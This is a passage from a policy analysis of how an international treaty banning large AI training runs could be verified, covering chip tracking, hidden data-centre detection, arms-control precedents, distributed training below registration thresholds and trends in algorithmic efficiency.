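This accounting would have to be very precise to enforce the draft treaty. The treaty's training threshold is about 3% of the computation that 10,000 H100s can perform in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If inspectors assumed 40% but the chips ran at 42%, the operator could hide 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of forbidden training while accounting truthfully for everything else. For 100,000 chips, the inspectors' error would have to be below 0.3%. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best utilisation a given job can achieve is an unsolved problem. A higher training threshold would make the accounting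 much easier, but it would also permit more capable models.

Companies and governments will worry about espionage, since a repeated run uses the developer's weights, data and code. The trusted computer would therefore have to sit in a place that both sides can guard, and it should release only the result of the check. A system that logs what people compute could also help an oppressive government monitor its own citizens. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by monitoring only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. This definition excludes the small clusters that the draft treaty would register.

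### How much of this exists?

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 proposed "hardware-level" mechanisms by how close they are to use. The term is loose, since the mechanisms include inspections and export controls. Six appear at two levels of readiness because they come in different versions, so the numbers in the table add up to 26.

| Level | Meaning | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
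| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | 8 | Cloud providers' records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | 7 | Customer identity checks, location verification by software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | FLOP counters on chips, checks on declared training runs, off-switches |
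| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | 3 | Training runs that start only after several governments sign |

Domestic rules can mostly rely on the first two levels. A regulator that wants companies to report large training runs can use cloud providers' records and check who the customers are. An agreement between the United States and China would also need location verification and some way for chips to prove what software they are running. Secure versions of both need more research.

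A treaty with many members would depend mainly on the third level, which includes FLOP counters, checks on declared runs and off-switches. On Ansari's list, only the mechanism that makes a training run wait for several governments to sign is speculative in every version. A treaty would benefit from it but could do without it. The other two speculative entries are networking limits built into the chip and political acceptance of remote disabling.

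The main obstacle is development time. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into widespread use. If they had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be in widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari guesses that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to impose such features until between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little room for delay. Governments that badly wanted the technology could probably speed up development. Ansari's ratings come from one person's reading of the published literature and may miss classified or proprietary work.

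### Smugglers and states

How secure a chip needs to be depends on who is attacking it. Most smugglers want to resell chips quickly, so tampering only needs to cost more than the chip is worth to them. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and chip makers can address many of those with existing techniques. A government can keep a chip in a laboratory indefinitely and take it apart with specialised equipment.

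Researchers have repeatedly defeated protected hardware, and its makers generally do not promise that it will withstand a sophisticated attacker with physical access. Nvidia's current protections are meant for data centres where customers share machines and the building's owner is not considered a threat, but under a treaty the owner is the party inspectors have to worry about.

Ansari argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof hardware, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. He thinks opening and modifying thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state. This argument is weaker for a small hidden project. At the price Scher and colleagues assumed, 2,500 H100s cost about $80 million, and a government might well pay another $80 million to unlock them. Ansari worries more about sabotage at the factory, where one hidden flaw could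 affect a whole production run.

Both sides would also have to trust each other's chips. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a compliance report from a Huawei chip, and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust one from an Nvidia chip. Baker and colleagues suggest checking samples of the finished hardware against the published design, but nobody can yet do this reliably.

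### Chips already in use

Location verification can work on some chips already sold, including H100s, but operating licences of the kind Petrie describes need chips with new circuits. A very large stock of chips without those circuits could build up while they are being developed. If the world's AI compute kept doubling every nine months from the equivalent of 15 million H100s in January 2026, it would reach 60 million after 18 months of development and about 600 million after four years. A treaty could prevent much of this growth by limiting chip production, but the old chips would then take longer to replace.

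Devices outside the chip could help sooner. Baker and colleagues describe power meters and similar sensors, as well as network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions of both to existing chips, and each side could examine the devices before installing them. But many of these technologies do not exist yet, and the researchers expect cheats could get round them until there is substantial progress.

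Until then, a treaty would have to rely heavily on people. Inspectors could seal server cabinets so that nobody could open them without leaving a trace, and cameras could show whether anyone removed a machine or brought in new cables. Inspectors who lived near the site could investigate a broken seal the same day. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now but points out that it takes a lot of labour and that periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors would allow continuous monitoring but would require even more labour.

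Paying inspectors seems affordable for the largest sites. A team of 20 at each of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's list would total 1,720 people. Stationing inspectors at every cluster of 17 chips would cost far more, which is one reason the draft treaty would move chips into declared facilities.

With seals and cameras in place, the chips also need less built-in protection against tampering, because a state that wanted to modify 2,500 chips would first have to get them out of sealed cabinets and past the inspectors. But seals and cameras cannot show what the chips are computing, and a state could run a forbidden job without touching a cabinet. To detect that job, inspectors would need either a report from data centre staff or a working method of verifying workloads. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with employees. These need little new technology,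 but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

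## Could a banned training project be hidden?

A secret data centre would be easy to hide if it had 100 chips but hard to hide if it had 100,000. Repeating a GPT-4-sized training run within a year would take around 2,500 H100s, and detection is already unreliable at that size. A project could also split the training among many small sites so that none attracted attention.

### One large secret site

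A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts (MW), according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Kryś and colleagues equate 100 MW with the electricity use of around 80,000 households, so the site would use as much as a small city. Nearly all of that electricity would turn into heat, so the site would also need large cooling equipment.

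At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours and complete the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example in nine days. Inspectors would therefore have to find the site while its owners were still building it or installing the chips. An alarm a month after training began would be too late to stop the run, though it might still prevent the next one.

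Satellites are the obvious way to look for a hidden data centre because they don't need the host country's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the best clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, and it recognised every one above 10 MW but missed all four below that size.

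The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the figures for the largest sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Data centres with at least this much power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling plant, high-voltage power supply | Around 140 above 100 MW in 2023 |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
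| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A project with 2,500 H100s would draw about 3 MW, which is below the level at which Clymer's software worked. The 10 MW level is also uncertain. The owners of the data centres used to establish it were not trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from one study. They would not rule out a state hiding a cluster of 10,000 H100s, or even 100,000, if it actively concealed the site, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but they do not publish their results.

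Electricity records can narrow the search because AI chips use power at a nearly constant rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have flat demand, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. That is feasible for large sites. If a team could check 50 sites a year, 27 teams could visit all 1,325 data centres above 10 MW within a year. Checking 30,000 smaller data centres would take 600 teams, and that excludes the millions of ordinary businesses with a demand of 0.1 MW.

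Inspectors would also need the electricity company to hand over its records. In the most important case, the suspect is a state with power over its electricity companies. Satellite images are a useful check on the records because the suspect doesn't control the images.

Sales records can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

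The bound is 400 times the size of a GPT-4-scale project, which is not very reassuring. It reflects what people outside government can learn from public sources, and most of the million chips probably have innocent owners. A government could lower the bound a lot by ordering sellers to hand over their customer lists.

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and one project can be spread across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if authorities tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Any chips missed in that search could stay hidden for years.

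### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They think that each layer, fully developed, could confirm compliance on its own, so a weakness in one would not ruin the whole system. Three layers use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

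Equipment such as power meters is of limited use against a secret site, because it can only be attached to a data centre that has been found. Finding the site would mostly depend on the three human layers. Satellite images and public information could supplement them, though Baker and colleagues call these supplements less robust.

Interviewers could ask employees separately about their work and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies already watch foreign technology programmes and do not need the other side's consent.

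However, these three layers are less independent than they may appear. A small, loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and would give foreign spies few people to recruit. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers, so somebody might well talk, but one with 2,500 chips needs far fewer people.

### How likely is detection?

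Nuclear inspectors at the IAEA aim for a probability of about 90% of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). They also aim to detect diversions quickly, for example within one month for separated plutonium, which a state could soon turn into a weapon. The paper applies the 90% figure to secret enrichment plants as well, which seems too optimistic because the IAEA's goal is for material that a state has already declared, and finding an unknown plant is a different and harder task.

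The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate by the AI Futures Project for Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China in its scenario *AI 2040*. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, quotes the estimate: China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute for a secret project (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent.

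This range would be 15,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents if applied to the world's stock in January 2026. Even the low end is six times what a hidden project would need to repeat a GPT-4-sized run within a year. The project's own median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents because it expects the stock to be much larger by the time of the agreement.

The estimate covers only the acquisition of the chips. It leaves out the further chances the United States would have to discover the project during training. According to the post, many members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. The interval is a careful guess, because nobody has tested any of this against a real attempt to evade a treaty by hiding chips.

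A secret project of this size matters more if other projects have stopped. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects, which continue under the plan with far more compute. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require the declared projects to stop, so a secret project could get ahead even if it progressed slowly. A complete halt therefore needs much better detection than a managed slowdown.

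### What arms control suggests

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with both declared and secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the usual system, in which states report the amounts and locations of all their nuclear material and international inspectors regularly check those reports. To look for undeclared sites, inspectors use their own limited information and voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies.

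This system failed badly in Iraq. The country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers learned that Iraq had spent about a decade secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting, but the earlier inspectors had in practice gone only to the places where Iraq declared material. Western intelligence agencies had also missed much of the programme, although it employed thousands of people.

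The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that supplements ordinary inspections. States that accept it must declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take swabs and soil samples, which may contain traces of enriched uranium years after enrichment has ended.

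An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where routine nuclear inspections covered only declared sites. Inspectors would need the right to enter other buildings too, but they would have no equivalent of the swabs that pick up traces of nuclear material. If the owners had erased the disks and removed the machines, an inspector would find an empty hall with a strong power supply, which is weak evidence of banned training.

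The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on insiders to expose a hidden project. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention included no inspections that could have settled the matter. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

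The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its size alone did not expose it. Its scientists risked severe punishment and had few ways to contact a foreign government, which makes this an extreme case. But a state that secretly trains a banned model would probably treat its staff similarly, and a reward from another country would be of little use to someone who could not leave.

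The START treaties are the most encouraging precedent. They limited large objects such as missile silos, bombers and submarines, which satellites can see, and they let each side visit the other's bases. Under New START, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads, but warheads in storage did not count towards the treaty's limits. Inspectors also visited only declared sites and didn't search the country for hidden weapons. START is therefore good evidence that rivals can count each other's declared chips, but only weak evidence that they could find a secret cluster.

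In some ways, AI should be easier to inspect than nuclear weapons. A small centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and needs far less electricity than 100,000 AI chips. A handful of companies supply the main parts of advanced chips, whereas many countries mine uranium. But only a few countries enrich uranium, so an unexpected enrichment plant is suspicious in itself, while an unexpected data centre could have an ordinary use, such as running a bank's computers.

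Military data centres would be the hardest places to inspect, because a government has legitimate reasons to keep their work secret. Nuclear agreements faced the same problem. Ordinary IAEA inspection rules let a state withdraw nuclear material from monitoring for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors, which leaves a gap in monitoring. Under START, inspectors counted warheads that were covered to hide their design. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in a military data centre without seeing the data.

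Counting chips would not show whether they were training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough to send text answers to users but not to coordinate a large training run, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

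The arrangement would stop one run from using a whole site, but it would not enforce a very low threshold. At 40% utilisation, a single group of 128 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months. The same group would need about 19 years to complete the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example. The arrangement would therefore work much better for a treaty that banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP than for the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

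The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political challenges. A treaty banning training does not need those rules. It could exempt weapons themselves, since the few chips inside a drone are of little use for training a large model.

### One model at many small sites

Until recently, a large training run needed its chips close together because they constantly exchange data. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 200 gigabytes (GB). Several sites each train a copy of the model on different data. If they exchange 200 GB of updates after every training step, and a step takes ten seconds, each site needs a connection of

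200 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 s = 160 gigabits per second (Gbps)

Only specialised fibre-optic links are that fast. In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. If they exchange updates once every 500 steps, the average falls to

160 Gbps ÷ 500 = 0.32 Gbps

A good home internet connection can handle this. The example is realistic, since Kryś and colleagues report that recent methods have often cut communication by as much as a factor of 500. Google DeepMind published the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a later version that cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. Clark points out that much of AI policy assumes that controlling AI means monitoring large data centres, which is no longer true if developers can train with such methods.

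A training run divided among several sites needs more chips than a run in one building to produce an equally good model. While the sites work alone, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging the copies wastes some of what each has learned. The waste grows with the number of copies and the time between exchanges. In the simplest version, each site also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Low-communication training makes location less important, but Kryś and colleagues stress that it does not reduce the amount of compute a developer needs.

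Models trained in public experiments across distant sites are still far behind the leading models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on several continents to train INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues note that such models did worse on tests than others of similar size, although their developers mainly wanted to show that the approach was possible.

Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind as of spring 2026, had 73 billion weights and used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Llama 3.1 405B used about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used nearly 140 times as much.

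Large companies have also split training across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Any regulator would already know about sites that large. The concern about hidden training is with sites too small to require registration.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded from a simulation that sites each below every proposed registration threshold could together exceed existing and proposed training thresholds. The hardware would cost from about $2 million to $3.8 billion. The simulation extrapolates far beyond any tested scale, since its main assumptions come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights.

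The lower end of this range is more credible than the upper end. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is twice what Covenant-72B used, so a divided run of that size would be a small step from what people have already done in public. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 200 times Covenant-72B's total. Rahman works at MIRI, and his finding exposes a weakness in MIRI's own draft treaty, so he is unlikely to have gone looking for this result.

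### What can authorities do about divided training?

Limiting everyone's internet speed would be an extreme measure, and Rahman thinks a determined state could get round it. He also doubts that internet companies could recognise divided training from their customers' traffic, because most traffic is encrypted and the training may add only a modest amount. He recommends four other measures, and the table gives his ratings of how well each would work and how much it would burden people who are not training in secret.

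| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration threshold for memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements, and "low burden" may be optimistic for challenge inspections, which allow inspectors to enter a building at short notice.

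#### A threshold for memory

The draft treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100s counts only computing power, but memory also affects how useful a site is for divided training. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which reduces the waste from splitting the run. Rahman would therefore also require registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

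A project that stayed under both limits would have to train a smaller model or split each copy of the model across several sites, and both options are inefficient. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of secretly training a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about 50%. It would also require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. A state could afford the extra cost, but the larger number of sites would give investigators more chances to find one.

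The change would add little work for regulators, because they can look up a chip's memory as easily as its speed. Most small users would be unaffected, since research workstations usually have four to eight chips and graphics companies mostly use cards with a different kind of memory. Some owners of newer chips would have to register smaller clusters than before. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the memory limit would apply from ten H200s, whereas the computing limit alone would allow 16 without registration.

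#### A registry of chips

A chip registry is especially useful against training divided across several sites, because such a project needs more chips than it would in a single building and cannot easily use fewer. If the chips also had location checks, authorities could see when registered chips gather in unexpected places or stop reporting at the same time.

Registering the clusters would be manageable. If all the compute that the five largest owners did not hold as of January 2026 were in clusters of 17 H100s, just over the treaty's limit, there would be about 250,000 clusters. Many countries register far more cars than that. But at 50 visits a year per team, inspectors would need 5,000 teams to visit each cluster once a year, so they would have to choose a sample.

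A registry would intrude on businesses mainly by revealing how much hardware each one has, which competitors would like to know. It would not require anyone to show their code or data. Its biggest weakness is the stock of unregistered older chips. Rahman notes that a divided training run can combine different types of chip, so a project could supplement its registered hardware with them.

#### Rewards for whistleblowers

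A project with hundreds of sites would probably need more staff than a single data centre with the same computing power, because someone has to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. Any of those employees could report the project. A whistleblower programme would also work against projects that use older chips that cannot report their location.

Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman would add rewards for reporting banned training runs.

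Under California's SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million, so a whistleblower's reward of 10 to 30% of the penalty would be at most $100,000 to $300,000. That is probably too little for an AI engineer who risks a well-paid career. A share of the hardware's value could be a stronger incentive. For a hidden project with 2,500 H100s, worth about $80 million, the same percentages would yield $8 million to $24 million. Large rewards also attract false reports, which somebody has to investigate.

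Whistleblowers need legal protection as well as money. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025, AI employees in the United States had no dedicated whistleblower protection and had to rely on a patchwork of state laws. SB 53 has since protected some employees in California who report serious risks. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to include such protections in a law on automated AI research.

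Companies may fear that employees will reveal trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues argue that lawmakers can design whistleblower protections to prevent this, and Baker and colleagues suggest private reporting channels with a narrow scope. This makes whistleblowing one of the least intrusive measures in a country with independent courts. In a dictatorship it may achieve almost nothing, which is consistent with the Soviet experience and Rahman's low rating of whistleblowing against states.

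#### Challenge inspections

A tip or a gap in the registry rarely proves a violation, so inspectors need to visit the suspected site. Challenge inspections would let them do this at short notice, before the owners could remove the evidence. Rahman thinks these inspections suit training that is split across several sites, because finding one site may lead investigators to the rest. He recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, since training that uses newer methods can continue after losing some sites.

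Inspections have a modest cost per visit but are more intrusive than the other measures. A small cluster could be in an office or a private home, and in many countries the police would need a warrant to enter. Governments could also use the inspections to spy on foreign companies. Limiting inspectors to counting chips and recording serial numbers would reduce that risk, but they would learn less about what the chips were used for.

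New START allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's declared bases, and the visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Rahman cites these inspections as a precedent but wrongly describes them as 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because it allows members to demand an inspection of any suspected site in another member state. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

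An AI treaty could make these visits routine by letting each side inspect a fixed number of sites of its choice each year without having to accuse anyone. The United States might inspect 100 undeclared Chinese sites a year, and China 100 American ones. Since 100 visits couldn't cover a whole country, each side would still depend on its spies, its satellites and the chip registry to choose the right buildings.

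## Does training compute still measure what a model can do?

Even if inspectors found every chip, a limit on training compute would fail if developers could build a dangerous model while staying under it. This becomes more likely as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute and to improve models after training.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most detailed case for regulating by training compute. They argue that models trained with more compute usually predict text better, that models that predict text better are usually more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. None of these connections is perfect, so they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

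They prefer training compute to other measures for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the compute from its plans before training starts, which gives a regulator time to demand precautions such as better security. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing any code or data. Rules based on compute mostly spare small developers, because compute is expensive. At the low rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 per hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less useful, but training the same design with less compute produces a worse model.

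Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter. Developers would report and test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. The EU's AI Act works in roughly this way, since a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing.

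Unlike the EU's AI Act, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training above its threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so there would be no model above that level to test. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone if developers can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary, which a ban on training does not allow. They also think that, other things being equal, stricter rules should have higher thresholds, whereas the treaty combines the strictest rule with the lowest threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold to leave a buffer for better algorithms. That may be a good reason, but it is a separate argument that the case for the EU's threshold does not support.

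### The case against thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points out that neither the EU nor the US government explained why it chose its threshold (10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively). Researchers can predict fairly well how much a model's errors in predicting text will shrink with more compute, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular ability will appear. Models' ability to write code has improved quite steadily with scale, while other abilities have improved erratically.

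Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters (weights) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem, because a model's size is not the same as its training compute. A common approximation is

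training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 4 × 10²⁴. So Falcon is 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. The smaller model did win with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, but the gap is much narrower than the parameter counts suggest.

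She also finds loopholes in how the rules count FLOP. Many products combine several models, and the rules do not make clear whether to add up the compute used to train all of them. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping the biological share below half. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that lower threshold sixfold but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

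Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds. A filter can be crude if better tests follow it, and if the connection between compute and risk weakens, they expect it to do so gradually. But this reply only covers harmless models that the filter catches by mistake, because a dangerous model that falls below the threshold never gets the better tests.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds make matters worse by giving companies another incentive to use less compute. The extra incentive is probably small, because anyone who spends $70 million on a training run already wants to spend less. It matters most near the threshold, where a company planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut it by a tenth, lose almost no capability and avoid the rules. Nvidia similarly designed chips that fell just under the export limits.

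### How fast is training getting cheaper?

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly it improved between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula that relates a model's prediction error, L, to its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

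L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as giving a model more parameters and data, and that this effect grows by a fixed percentage each year. They then estimated the growth rates that best fitted 231 language models.

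"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls almost threefold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate covers only how well models predict text after pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It excludes improvements that developers make afterwards.

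Estimates based on a broader idea of capability are higher. A December 2025 estimate based on many benchmarks is about sixfold a year, but its range runs from onefold, which would mean no progress, to 50-fold. Aaron Scher of MIRI, the treaty's lead author, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold in 2025. He measured how much less compute developers need to match a capability that someone else has already reached. Barnett cites the full span, from threefold to 60-fold.

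These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up often takes less compute than being first, since a latecomer can use better data, newer methods and the output of stronger models. Catching up is the more relevant measure for a ban, which has to stop anyone from reaching a capability known to be dangerous with little compute. But if a ban stopped the leaders, latecomers would have no new models to learn from, and catching up would probably get harder. Scher's estimate may therefore be too high for a world with a treaty, and it also favours his institute's view that governments must act soon.

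### What this would do to a ban

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by the same factor every year. The time until it reaches a lower level is

years = ln(compute today ÷ lower level) ÷ ln(annual factor)

If the requirement falls threefold each year, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years. The last column of the table uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s can supply in a year at 40% utilisation. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

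| Annual fall in compute needed | Years to 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP (treaty's ban) | Years to 2 × 10²³ FLOP (16 H100s for a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

If we count from December 2026, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could reproduce a 10²⁶ FLOP model within a year of starting by around mid-2028 at the fastest rate, or by 2032 at the slowest. This would not require breaking the registration rules, and satellites or electricity records would be very unlikely to reveal a cluster that small.

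Nobody knows whether 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a dangerous model today. If it takes 10²⁷, every figure in the table rises by the time the compute needed takes to fall tenfold, which is 2.1 years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. So even greatly underestimating the dangerous level gives a regime only a few more years, unless progress slows down.

### Does efficiency depend on scale?

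Progress might well slow under a ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a factor of ten. Including other improvements from the literature, they could explain less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

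Most of the rest seems to come from inventions that help more as models grow. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch to an early form of transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A later correction to how developers balance model size against data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress that the researchers could account for.

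If this is right, part of the seemingly steady algorithmic progress comes from growing budgets. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and each increase has drawn more benefit from the transformer without any new invention. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would stop that part of the progress. The rest would depend on rare inventions like the transformer, so the smooth rates in the table could overstate progress for many years and then suddenly understate it when one arrived.

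Other evidence also favours lower rates. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements overlap. One set should have produced a 21.7-fold gain if the effects multiplied, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. They also cite the researcher Whitfill's argument that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, because newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, which makes the two effects hard to separate. His correction would lower the average rate over 11 years to about twofold a year. An unregistered cluster would then need nine years to catch up with today's 10²⁶ FLOP models, instead of 5.7.

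But these findings are less reassuring about small clusters than they seem. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. With 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer could train one over a thousand times as large, with about 40 billion parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would therefore already get much of the benefit of scale. The experiments also did not cover improvements made after pre-training.

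Barnett warns that progress could also speed up if a new approach to AI needs far less compute, or if AI systems do AI research themselves. The table is best read as a range of possibilities for planning, not as a forecast. A regime that works only at the slowest rate would be risky to rely on.

### Compute spent after pre-training

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, developers usually spent about 1% as much compute on a model after pre-training as during it. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They therefore recommended counting only pre-training compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

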